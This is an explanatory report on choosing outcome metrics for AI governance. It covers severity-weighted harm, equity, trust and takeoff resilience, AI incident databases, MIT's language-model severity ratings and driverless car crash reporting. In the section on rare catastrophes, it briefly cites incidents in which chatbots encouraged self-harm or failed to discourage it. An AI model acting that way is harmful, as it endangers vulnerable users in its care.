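# Choosing performance metrics for AI governance: safety, equity, trust and resilience

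## What an outcome measure is, and the four proposed for AI governance

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022), the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook on the subject, defines AI governance as the norms and institutions that shape how AI is built and deployed, together with the policy and research efforts to make this go well. Laws are the most visible part, but it also includes technical standards, company policies and the bodies that write or enforce them. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) also counts norms that arise among technology firms, investors and non-governmental organisations.

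An outcome measure is a number that describes something AI governance is meant to change outside the governing institutions, such as how many people AI systems injure or how employers treat job applicants.

### From inputs to outcomes

Evaluators of public programmes already have terms for the steps between a policy and its effects. *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), a guide from INTRAC, a British charity that trains aid organisations, describes a "results chain" of inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact. The definitions go back to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy states. They originated in foreign aid, but the OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* says they can be used in any field of public policy.

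New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor check their hiring software for bias. The inputs are the officials' salaries, the auditors' hours and the employers' records of past applicants. The process (INTRAC's "activities") is the audit, which calculates how often the software advances candidates of each sex and race. The output is a published report. The outcome is whether qualified applicants whom the software used to screen out now get interviews. The impact comes later and might be a narrower pay gap. Outcomes and impacts differ mostly in timing, and INTRAC acknowledges that agencies do not distinguish them consistently.

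Each step can succeed while the next one fails. The auditor may calculate correctly and the report may appear on time, but the employer may keep using the same software. Outcomes can also improve without the rule, as when a labour shortage forces firms to interview people they used to ignore. The OECD's *Working Definitions* (2002) define outcomes as the effects on society of what government bodies produce and note that governments usually do not control them completely, which is probably one reason officials like to count reports.

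### What existing metrics record

Most AI governance metrics measure outputs or earlier stages rather than outcomes. Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, reviewed 130 studies and described what people currently measure in each of four parts of governance and how strong the evidence is.

| Part of governance | Metrics in use | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Risk tier assigned, share of experts who agree, scenario reports | Moderate |
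| Justification | Completeness of documentation, timeliness of audit filings, conformity with checklists | High for process, weak for outcome |
| Monitoring | Statistical drift in data, time to detect and respond to faults, volume of escalated complaints | Moderate |
| Intervention | Number of human overrides, speed of response, number of withdrawn versions | Weak for the most advanced AI, strong for medical software |

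The row on justification is closest to the audit rule. It covers rights impact assessments, public registers of algorithms, and model cards (short documents on a model's uses and limits). Amin and colleagues find that this paperwork is extensive but not connected to any measurable reduction in harm.

Their review warrants some caution. The text gives the number of records retrieved as 4,286, but the table of database searches adds up to 589. The "near-zero correlation" they report between paperwork and safety seems more like a judgment about the literature than a computed statistic. The index they propose as a remedy also gives 35 percent of its weight to whether developers can trace each safety constraint to a documented value with the right signatures, which is again a record of procedure.

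Research using other methods supports the same conclusion, though. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 computing papers, in a search that ended in early 2024. About 57 percent of the measures assessed the model, 43 percent assessed its output (the score or text it produces), and only 25 percent assessed how users interact with that output. A measure could fall into several groups. The papers gave little guidance on how a score relates to harm people experience, or on how bad a score must be to warrant a design change.

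Comparisons between governments have a similar limit. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union and ties each score to a provision in an official document. It states that the scores do not estimate enforcement or policy outcomes. Such scores can miss a problem described in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of North Carolina. New AI laws, lists of the systems in use and oversight teams may still leave residents with nothing they can invoke themselves. Officials may follow all their own rules while a resident never learns that software helped decide their case.

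### Proxies, validity and reliability

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what one wants to know, as the number of audits filed does for fair hiring. Proxies are common and often harmless. Height in centimetres, an example from Rismani and colleagues, is a simple indicator of a person's size. It is good enough for choosing a bicycle but may be a poor guide to a dose of medicine.

How far a measure can be trusted depends on its validity and reliability. Validity is how well it captures what it is meant to measure, and reliability is how closely repeated or independent measurements agree. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too high every morning is reliable but not valid. Counts of filed documents tend to have the same problem. Two clerks who go through the same folder will get the same number, but that number may have little to do with how applicants fare.

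*Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (Jacobs, 2021) gives an example of a measure used within hiring software. A firm that wants to find good employees cannot observe "employee quality" directly, so it might instead use their average salary over the last three years. That figure is precise and easy to check, but pay already differs by sex and race, and software that treats salary as quality will carry those differences into the next round of hiring.

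### The four candidates

Severity-weighted harm adds up the injuries, losses and other harms that AI systems have already caused or contributed to, giving more weight to severe harms. It expresses the total relative to how much the systems are used. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which proposes its own severity-based method, notes that most existing frameworks have no concrete way to quantify real-world harm from data and leave practitioners to decide what "high risk" means.

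Distributional equity concerns how benefits and burdens fall across people or groups. It can apply to individual decisions, such as whether hiring software advances men and women at similar rates, or to a whole society, such as who earns income from AI. A measure of gaps between groups does not show how well the groups fare overall, so software that rejects every applicant would count as treating them equally.

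Public trust is a state of mind, and researchers mostly measure it by asking people. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in which 59 percent of the US public and 55 percent of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Trust differs from trustworthiness, which is whether a system or institution deserves to be trusted. Good advertising can lead people to trust a dangerous product, so more trust is welcome only when it is deserved.

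Resilience to takeoff is a society's capacity to absorb the shock of takeoff, keep its essential functions going and recover. Takeoff is the passage from AI around human level to AI far beyond it. It is fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes years or decades. Because takeoff is still in the future, a measure of resilience has to rely on what can be observed beforehand, much as an engineer judges whether a bridge could withstand a flood that may come decades later.

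Trust and resilience are less clearly outcomes than safety and equity. They qualify because both are conditions in the world that a policy can change, but people want them largely for the sake of something else. For example, people want resilience so that a later shock does less damage.

### Weights and exposure

Severity-weighted harm is the only one of the four with an obvious general formula:

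H = (Σ nₖ × wₖ) / E

Here nₖ is the number of harms at severity level k, wₖ is the severity weight for that level, and E is the exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. The sign Σ means that number times weight is added up across all levels. The formula includes exposure because a busy restaurant kitchen will have more burnt fingers than one that opens only at weekends, even if its cooks are more careful.

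The weights are harder to find. Levels such as "minor", "serious" and "fatal" form an ordinal scale, which ranks harms without measuring how far apart they are. Ranks alone can't be used in the sum, so someone has to decide how much worse each level is than the one below it.

The weights given to different injuries can change which system looks safer. Suppose two fleets of delivery robots each cover two million kilometres in a year. Fleet A causes 40 bruises and 5 broken bones, and fleet B causes 100 bruises and 2 broken bones. Let a bruise weigh 1. If a broken bone weighs 10, fleet A scores (40 + 50) / 2 = 45 per million kilometres and fleet B scores (100 + 20) / 2 = 60, so A looks safer. If a broken bone weighs 30, A scores 95 and B scores 80, so B looks safer. The fleets tie at a weight of 20. More accident data would not settle which weight is right, because that depends on how many bruises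 people would accept to avoid one broken bone.

### Measurement as governance

Jacobs argues that choices of this kind are acts of governance. Fairness, creditworthiness and risk to society can't be observed directly, so to measure one of them, someone has to define it, pick something observable and connect the two. The assumptions behind each step reflect values and usually go unstated, yet they determine which systems pass as fair and which people belong in which category. One would expect a governing body to decide such matters. On this view, an engineer makes policy by giving a database two options for gender or by assigning a broken bone a weight of 10.

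Jacobs recommends two tests to make such decisions explicit. Content validity concerns whether people share a coherent understanding of the concept and whether the measure matches it. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the measure. This second idea comes from Samuel Messick, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, who held that the definition of a measure affects how people use it and so changes the world it describes. Teaching to the test is a familiar example. A narrow definition of fairness can also worsen inequality by letting people label an unequal result "fair".

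North Carolina offers some support for the argument. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya*, the AI policies in effect there concern what the state can see, and the one remedy enacted addresses a harm with an intentional offender and a named victim. A resident harmed by an agency's own software may have no offender to identify and may not even know that software was involved. A later count of harms based on these policies would probably miss that person.

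Some measures are still better than others. A severity weight is a value judgement whether a legislature debates it or a contractor chooses it, but the public can contest the one debated in the legislature. Who should make the final decision once the assumptions are public is a political question outside the scope of the two tests.

### Benefits, and earlier lists of criteria

Measuring only harm also means choosing to leave benefits out. Saari and Mügge, in a 2026 article that Papakonstantinou and colleagues summarise, object that risk management frameworks narrow attention to harms that officials can define, measure and reduce, often leaving out questions of social value, distribution and public benefit. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten governance instruments, including the EU AI Act (the European Union's main law on AI) and a consumer label, and found that none requires evidence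 of benefit to the people a system serves. They fear that no one will attempt more than the legal minimum. They had some reason to find a gap, because their paper argues for a new certification scheme and they produced the scores through their own desk research. But *Deciding how to respond* (2025) similarly criticises the EU AI Act for having no mechanism to assess benefits to society alongside risks.

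A program that reads X-rays adds to H whenever it misses a tumour but gets no credit for finding one that a doctor would have overlooked. Comparing H with the harm rate of whatever the program replaced partly fixes this, because it counts harm avoided. Harm avoided is hard to measure, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as what the economist wants and what no dashboard measures directly. The comparison still leaves out benefits that go beyond avoiding harm, such as legal advice for someone who could never afford a lawyer. Measures of equity can include some of these, since benefits can be unevenly distributed too.

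Earlier lists of criteria for judging AI policy were broader. In a research agenda quoted in *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), Dafoe wanted AI governance to promote decisions that are effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive. Bostrom and colleagues drew up a longer list of desirable qualities for a world on the way to superintelligence, AI that greatly outstrips human abilities. Their "vector field" approach looks for the direction in which superintelligence should push policy, whatever one's starting politics, and sets no targets. For example, on almost any view of what states owe to foreigners, a state that could give everyone on Earth an excellent life with 0.1 percent of its output has a far stronger reason to give that share than a poor state has.

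| Candidate | What it describes | Nearest aim in Dafoe's agenda | Nearest desiderata in Bostrom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity-weighted harm | Past events | Safe | AI safety |
| Distributional equity | A distribution | Inclusive | Universal benefit: everyone exposed to the risk gets a share of the gains |
| Public trust | A state of mind | Legitimate | None |
| Resilience to takeoff | A capacity | Adaptive | Non-turbulence; speed and decisiveness; adaptability |

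The matches are loose, because AI safety in this list concerns a future danger, whereas a harm rate measures past harm, and legitimacy is closer to deserving trust than to having it. Bostrom and colleagues also separate desirable features of outcomes from desirable features of the process that leads to them. They place speed and adaptability under process, so much of what resilience covers would not count as an outcome in their scheme. Some of their desiderata have no counterpart among the four candidates. One is the humane treatment of digital minds, if such minds come to exist. Another is "expeditious progress", which includes bringing the benefits of AI soon enough for people now alive to enjoy them. Its absence from the four is an example of the omission that Saari and Mügge object to.

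## Counting harms by severity in the AI Incident Database

Calculating severity-weighted harm requires a list of harms and a severity level for each. The closest thing to such a list for AI as a whole is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news stories, court filings and other documents about harm involving AI. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the database, and anyone can submit a document. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use a language model to rate the severity of each incident. Together, the two projects provide the number of harms at each severity level, but not the severity weights or the exposure.

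### How a report becomes an incident

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is one source document, while an incident is the database's short account of an event, with a number, a date and usually a description of about 500 characters. An incident can have many reports attached. When a document comes in, an editor looks for an existing incident that it belongs to. If a second newspaper covers a crash already in the database, or a victim sues a year later, the editor adds the new document to the existing incident. Without this rule, the incident count would partly measure how long journalists kept covering each event.

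An editor opens a new incident only if there was a specific event, the editor can identify an AI system, there was harm or a credible near miss, the system helped cause the harm, and the evidence is adequate. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system need not be the only cause, or even the main one.

These questions exclude many AI failures. If a chatbot invents a court case in a draft, the error becomes an incident only when a lawyer files the draft. A near miss counts if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee who stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't count, because its safeguard worked. The database also records allegations without judging whether they are true.

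The hardest decision is what to count as a single incident. Editors may treat a coordinated campaign of fake videos as one incident, and may also list some of its episodes as separate incidents. Incident 1824, which the AI Incident Database listed in November 2026, was a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people. It adds one to the count, as does Incident 1825, in which a driverless bus hit a stone wall in Japan and injured nobody.

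*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, pools records from this database and two others and uses a language model to judge which ones describe the same event. When unsure, the model must keep records separate, because leaving a duplicate does less damage than erasing an incident by mistake. This rule is sensible for an archive, but it inflates the total because duplicates are counted as separate incidents.

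### What moves the count

Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, lists the new incident numbers every three months in *AI Incident Roundup*. The first four rows below come from the November 2025 edition and the February, May and August 2026 editions. The last row ends at incident 1828, the highest number on the database's front page in mid-November 2026.

| Period in which editors added the incidents | Incident numbers | New numbers | Per month |
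|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 | about 60 |

The highest incident number therefore rose by 46 percent in a little over a year. The number of separate incidents is slightly lower, because editors retire a number when they find a duplicate. The TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents had already risen by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Atherton told Booth that part of the rise reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

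Editors often add incidents to the database months or years after they happen, so the number added in a quarter doesn't measure the harm in that quarter. The August roundup lists 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. Only 56 are dated within those three months, and four have no date. The other 88, more than half, happened earlier, including 53 before 2026. The oldest happened in 2020.

Editors' interests also affect the counts. Fifteen of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and then worked backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place. Between February and April he had searched Balkan news and fact-checking services in the same way, so a batch from spring 2026 includes fake medical advertisements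 from Croatia and Bulgaria that date from 2024. These searches improve the archive by recovering events that the English-language press ignored, but they also make it harder to compare one quarter with another.

The OECD's monitor, which gathers news automatically, listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in December 2026, more than ten times the highest number in the AI Incident Database. The two totals don't cover quite the same thing, because the OECD's includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention.

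Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count combines: how readily people notice and report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. Only the last is the harm rate that a regulator would want to reduce. They add that databases built from news tend to favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and widespread ones. For driverless cars, researchers can use official crash reports to check how much the database misses, but most kinds of AI harm have no such record.

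### How the tracker rates severity

A count that gives the bus and the romance scam one point each needs a measure of severity, which MIT's AI Incident Tracker adds. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tracker's original procedure. A language model first reads all the reports on an incident, summarises it and lists the harms by category. In a separate call, the model rates the severity of each harm using only that list. Mylius split the task because commentary in the original articles had led the model to misclassify incidents. The model also writes a short justification for every rating, so a person can trace a mistake.

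The scale began with ten categories of harm, which Mylius adapted from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Five are material: physical harm to people, financial loss, and damage to the environment, property or infrastructure. The other five are malicious or toxic content, differential treatment (treating groups of people unequally), invasions of privacy, violations of civil rights and harm to democracy.

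MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* now has thirteen categories. The three newest are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each category has five severity levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic. In the earlier version, which had ten categories, a 2018 incident that harmed warehouse workers was rated 2 for direct physical harm, and another that year that harmed airline passengers and crew was rated 4.

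The scale limits how the ratings can be used in three ways. First, Negligible includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a deepfake scam that put no one in physical danger still gets the lowest physical rating. Second, Mylius intends the levels as relative measures within one category, so a 4 for privacy need not be as bad as a 4 for physical harm. Third, the scale rates single incidents, so it leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

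### The validation pilot

It is unclear how reliable such ratings can be. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) consider some uncertainty about the cause, extent and severity of harm unavoidable in this kind of work (*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). Early spot-checks of the tracker suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20 percent of incidents.

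MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful test. The team chose ten incidents, one from each of MIT's seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports independently, following the same instructions as the language model and using no outside information. They rated each incident's severity in the ten original categories and classified its cause, its risk domain and subdomain, and its risk level under the EU AI Act. They then discussed their differences and agreed on an answer for every item. The team compared these consensus answers with those of eight models: Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4 (the model in use at the time), Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

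For the severity ratings the team used quadratic weighted kappa, a standard measure of how far two raters agree on an ordered scale. It compares the disagreement between the raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here is the average squared gap between the two ratings, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

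The correction for chance matters a great deal when most ratings are the same. Suppose two reviewers each rate ten incidents, and each gives eight of them a 1 and two of them a 3. They agree on one of the 3s but choose different incidents for the other. They give the same rating to eight of the ten incidents, but seven of those eight are easy cases that both rated 1 because little had happened. The two disagreements each have a squared gap of 4, so the average across the ten incidents is 0.8. If one reviewer's ratings were in random order, the expected average would be 1.28. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.8/1.28, or about 0.38.

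MIT's two experts had an agreement score of 0.31 on severity, across 100 pairs of ratings (ten incidents in ten categories). This means their squared disagreements came to 69 percent of what chance would produce, which by a common convention is only "fair" agreement. They agreed more on the EU AI Act's risk levels, with a score of 0.56.

Several models matched or beat the experts' score of 0.31 without any change to their instructions. Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 beat it by the widest margins. Four of the eight models scored below zero on the AI Act's risk levels. The team then had Opus 4.6 study the errors and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five clarifications, Opus matched or exceeded the human level on every classification.

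Matching the experts' level of agreement is a weak test, because they agreed so little on severity. MIT tells users on its web pages that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. Haiku 4.5 passed this test easily, yet when the team ran each model three times on the same incidents, Haiku was the least consistent, averaging 69 percent against 94 percent for Opus 4.6. The comparison also probably favours the models, because the experts' score compares one individual with another, while each model's score compares it with an answer that two people had settled through discussion. Two individuals usually differ more from each other than either does from a settled answer.

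Another reason to be cautious about the improvement on the AI Act's levels is that the team tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents it had used to write them. MIT acknowledges that the sample was small and plans a larger study, with some incidents held back for checking. These findings suggest that the task is poorly defined or that news reports often lack the information needed to complete it, not that the language model is worse at it than people.

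### How weights can reverse a trend

Even if every harm's severity were rated perfectly, someone would still have to choose how much weight to give each severity level. That choice determined which fleet of delivery robots looked safer, and it can also determine whether a country appears to be making progress.

Suppose a country records 200 harms at level 2 in year A. In year B it records 100 at level 2 and 2 at level 5.

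| Weights for levels 1 to 5 | Year A | Year B | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 200 × 2 = 400 | 100 × 2 + 2 × 5 = 210 | Harm nearly halves |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 200 × 10 = 2,000 | 100 × 10 + 2 × 10,000 = 21,000 | Harm rises more than tenfold |

The two years tie if a level 5 harm weighs 50 times as much as a level 2 harm. If level 2 is a sprained ankle and level 5 is a death, most people would presumably put the ratio far above 50, which would make year B worse. If the levels describe financial losses, which year is worse depends on the amounts that define each level.

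Steep weights also magnify rating errors. If the model rates one of the two worst harms in year B as a 4 instead of a 5, the total falls from 210 to 209 with the weights 1 to 5, but from 21,000 to 12,000 with the steeper weights. Weights steep enough to reflect the severity of catastrophes therefore make the total depend mostly on the ratings of a few incidents, and in the pilot two experts often disagreed about ratings.

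Evenly spaced weights also count the lowest level of harm too heavily. In MIT's data of June 2026, 1,166 of 1,498 incidents are rated 1 for direct financial harm, and ten are rated 5. If the weights run from 1 to 5, the incidents with little or no financial harm add 1,166 points to the total and the ten worst add 50. Negligible harm would need a weight at or near zero. A single total for all AI harm would also need separate weights for each of the thirteen categories, 65 in all, because the same level can mean different severity in different categories.

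### Scores that try to do without weights

Some statisticians have looked for scores that use only the order of the levels. *AI Harmonics* introduced one called AIH, on the grounds that people may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than inconvenience, but are unlikely to agree on how much worse. The original version ranked the groups that suffered the harms, such as users, workers, artists and investors, rather than the harms themselves, so someone still had to decide whose injuries were more severe.

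Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, apply AIH to MIT's severity ratings for 1,498 incidents. Each incident has three ratings for each category of harm, one for direct harm, one for indirect harm and one for harm that the model infers from the description. Ratings in this file have six levels, from 0 to 5. To compute AIH for one category, they order the incidents from least to most severe and draw a curve that rises as the levels rise. The score is the area under the curve, and a higher score means that more of the incidents are rated near the top of the scale.

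That area has a simple form. Number the six levels from 1 (a rating of 0) to 6 (a rating of 5). Then

AIH = (average level number − ½) / 6

An average treats the levels as evenly spaced, so moving an incident from a rating of 1 to 2 raises AIH by as much as moving it from 4 to 5. The score was meant to avoid arbitrary distances between levels, but it has the same equal steps as weights of 1 to 5. *AI Harmonics* comes close to acknowledging this when it compares AIH with an older measure based on average rank, the Criticality Index, and notes that a linear formula converts each into the other. Their close agreement therefore follows from the algebra and offers little independent support for AIH.

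AIH also doesn't depend on how many harms there are. In the example above, it rises from 0.417 in year A to 0.426 in year B because the average harm became a little worse. It would still be 0.426 if year B had a million harms in the same proportions.

Giudici and colleagues' main proposal is a pair of multidimensional Gini indices. The ordinary Gini index measures how unequally a quantity, such as income, is spread over a population. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. It is calculated from the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of income that goes to the poorest 10 percent, the poorest 20 percent and so on. A Lorenz zonoid extends this curve to several quantities at once, forming a solid shape that gets fatter when the quantities are spread more unequally.

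Each category of harm has a table with five rows, for ratings 1 to 5, and three columns, for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Each cell gives the number of incidents with that rating and type of harm. The two indices measure how unequal the rows are. One is based on the distances between rows and the other on volumes, and they give similar rankings.

| Category of harm | Direct AIH | Rank | Distance-based Gini | Rank |
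|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.3588 | 1 | 0.3592 | 10 |
| Civil rights | 0.3162 | 2 | 0.3701 | 9 |
| Privacy | 0.3112 | 3 | 0.3784 | 8 |
| Financial | 0.3063 | 4 | 0.3909 | 6 |
| Differential treatment | 0.3047 | 5 | 0.3870 | 7 |
| Democracy | 0.2740 | 6 | 0.4196 | 5 |
| Physical | 0.2730 | 7 | 0.4377 | 4 |
| Property | 0.2595 | 8 | 0.4500 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | 0.2514 | 9 | 0.4592 | 2 |
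| Environmental | 0.2499 | 10 | 0.4612 | 1 |

AIH and the Gini index rank the types of harm in almost opposite orders. Environmental harm comes last on AIH and first on the Gini index because hardly any incident in the database involved it. If every incident had a rating of 1, AIH would be exactly 0.25, and environmental harm scores 0.2499. With five rows and three columns, the Gini index would be about 0.462 if all incidents were in a single row. Environmental harm scores 0.4612 because nearly all of them are.

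The index does not depend on which row that is. If all 1,498 incidents had been environmental catastrophes, the score would again be about 0.462. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity, prevalence, number of people affected or importance to society, but they still suggest that the top categories may deserve a closer look when governments set priorities. It is hard to see why, since a category can rank at the top because it has almost no incidents.

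AIH has a related weakness: it averages over every incident in the database, including those unrelated to the category being scored. According to MIT, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Most deepfakes cause no physical injury, so adding them to the database lowers the AIH for physical harm, even if robots and cars hurt as many people as before. Neither score includes exposure.

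Two years can sometimes be compared using only the order of the severity levels, by counting the harms at or above each level. If year B has no more harms than year A at any threshold, and fewer at one or more, then year B is better under any weights that rise with severity. In the example, year B has fewer harms at level 2 or above (102 against 200) but more at level 5 (2 against 0). Which year is better therefore depends on the weights, and any formula for ranking the two years requires choosing them.

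### Where weights could come from

Health researchers have a well-developed measure of the severity of injury and illness, the disability-adjusted life year, which equals one lost year of healthy life. A death counts as the number of years the person would otherwise have lived. A non-fatal condition counts as its duration in years multiplied by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (equivalent to death), which researchers derive from surveys in which people compare states of health. If a death counts as 40 years, and a broken wrist has a disability weight of 0.05 and lasts a tenth of a year, then the wrist counts as 0.005 years and the death counts 8,000 times as much. This measure would suit physical harm and perhaps psychological harm, but it would be of little use for a wrongful arrest or a leaked medical file, except where they damage someone's health.

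Money covers more categories of harm because it can express fraud and property damage directly. For injuries, economists estimate the value of preventing a death from what people would pay to reduce a small risk of dying, then value lesser injuries as fractions of that. The US Department of Transportation has counted a minor injury as 0.003 of a death, a serious one as 0.105 and a critical one as 0.593. These values don't rise in equal steps or by powers of ten, so they resemble neither set of weights in the example. But richer people can pay more to avoid the same risk, so without a correction, an identical injury would count for less in a poor country.

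For harms to democracy, privacy or civil rights, a panel of experts or citizens may be the only source of weights. The two experts in the pilot could not agree well on the level of a harm, and experts may find it harder still to agree on how many times worse one level is than another. When no data exist on the amount of harm, Mengesha and colleagues ask experts for a plausible range. They decline to give an estimate if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't reach a consensus. A panel on weights could adopt the same rule. Whatever the source of the weights, an agency could publish the ratio at which its conclusion would change, such as the 50 in the example, so that readers could check their own view against it.

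### Rare catastrophes

Even with good weights, the yearly total would be unstable if harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large events cause much of it. Suppose each step up the severity scale makes a harm ten times worse. If harms at each step are also ten times rarer, every level contributes the same amount to the long-run total. If they are only five times rarer, each level contributes twice as much as the one below, and the total for any one year depends heavily on whether a catastrophe occurred that year.

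If ordinary harms add 2,000 points a year and a catastrophe worth 10,000 points has a one in five chance of happening in any year, the long-run average is 4,000 points a year. But most years total 2,000 points, and a year with a catastrophe totals 12,000. A government that passes a law straight after a catastrophe will probably see harm fall by five-sixths the following year, even if the law has no effect.

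Even five years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that a law works. If the yearly risk is one in five without the law, the chance of five years in a row with no catastrophe is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If the law halves the yearly risk to one in ten, the chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, which is less than twice as high.

Something similar happens when a single record describes many cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two incidents with two cases of harm for 2024, and twelve incidents with between 10,014 and 110,025 cases for 2025. The number of incidents grew sixfold and the number of cases at least five-thousandfold, though the upper estimate for 2025 was about eleven times the lower one. Six of the twelve incidents concerned individuals and three were reports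 of safety tests, so nearly all of the increase in cases came from the other three, which described harm to large numbers of people.

One partial solution is to report catastrophes separately from the yearly trend. Another is to study near misses, which are more common than disasters. The AI Incident Database already accepts near misses, but MIT's scale rates the harm an incident caused, so a narrowly prevented disaster may receive the same rating as an event that was never dangerous.

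## Crash rates of driverless cars

Harm from AI is easiest to measure in driverless cars. A crash has a time and a place, police already grade the injuries, and miles driven are a natural measure of exposure. US companies must also report their crashes, so regulators don't depend on journalists to hear about them. But the official crash reports have mostly left out the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a rate, and deaths are still too rare to support firm conclusions.

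### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required crash reports since 2021 under a Standing General Order. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the current version, from 2025. A company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, a vehicle needed towing, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was hit. The order applies if the automated system was driving at the time or in the 30 seconds before.

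Companies report their less serious crashes monthly, and the 2025 version of the reporting rules narrowed this category. They can now leave out crashes that cause $1,000 or less in damage, unless their car was the only vehicle involved or hit something else. This mainly exempts bumps in which another driver runs into a stationary robotaxi. The total number of reported crashes would therefore fall after the change even if the cars drove as before.

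The exemption might also leave some minor injuries unreported. If someone goes home with a sore neck after a light bump from behind, the five-day rule may not apply because they did not go to hospital. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, maintains that companies must report every alleged injury. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) objects that the changes do not meaningfully address under-reporting by companies.

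In May 2026 NHTSA decided to leave its crash reporting order unchanged. It declined to require reports of near misses, citing the extra work for companies. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects, not as a basis for comparing rates, and the order doesn't require companies to report mileage. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent rule. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, the agency will consider requiring companies to report fleet sizes and miles driven.

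### The missing miles

California accounts for 55 percent of Waymo's driverless miles. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing and for deployment, which includes commercial service. Until 2026, companies had to report only their testing miles to the DMV, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025). The reported total fell from 9.1 million miles in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, probably because Waymo was moving from testing to paid service. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) puts the total above 9 million again in the year to November 2025. These figures leave out most of the driverless miles driven in the state.

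A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, does collect data on commercial trips. Companies have asked it to keep much of this data confidential, and SFCTA found that some requests had been "under review" for more than three years. San Francisco therefore knew of 681 collisions involving autonomous vehicles between July 2021 and May 2025 but had no public mileage data with which to calculate a crash rate.

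California DMV rules adopted in April 2026 fill part of the gap. Companies with deployment permits must report every quarter how many miles each vehicle drove itself. They must also send the state a copy of each federal crash report, and this duty would continue if NHTSA withdrew its order. The commission's separate requirements are unchanged, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

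The rules don't require companies to break down their miles by city or type of road. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), had asked for miles by county and large city, warning that their absence would severely limit comparisons. Waymo's own benchmark puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 2.7 times the rate in Los Angeles, so a company that shifted its cars from San Francisco to Los Angeles could appear to become safer without driving any better.

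### Waymo's record

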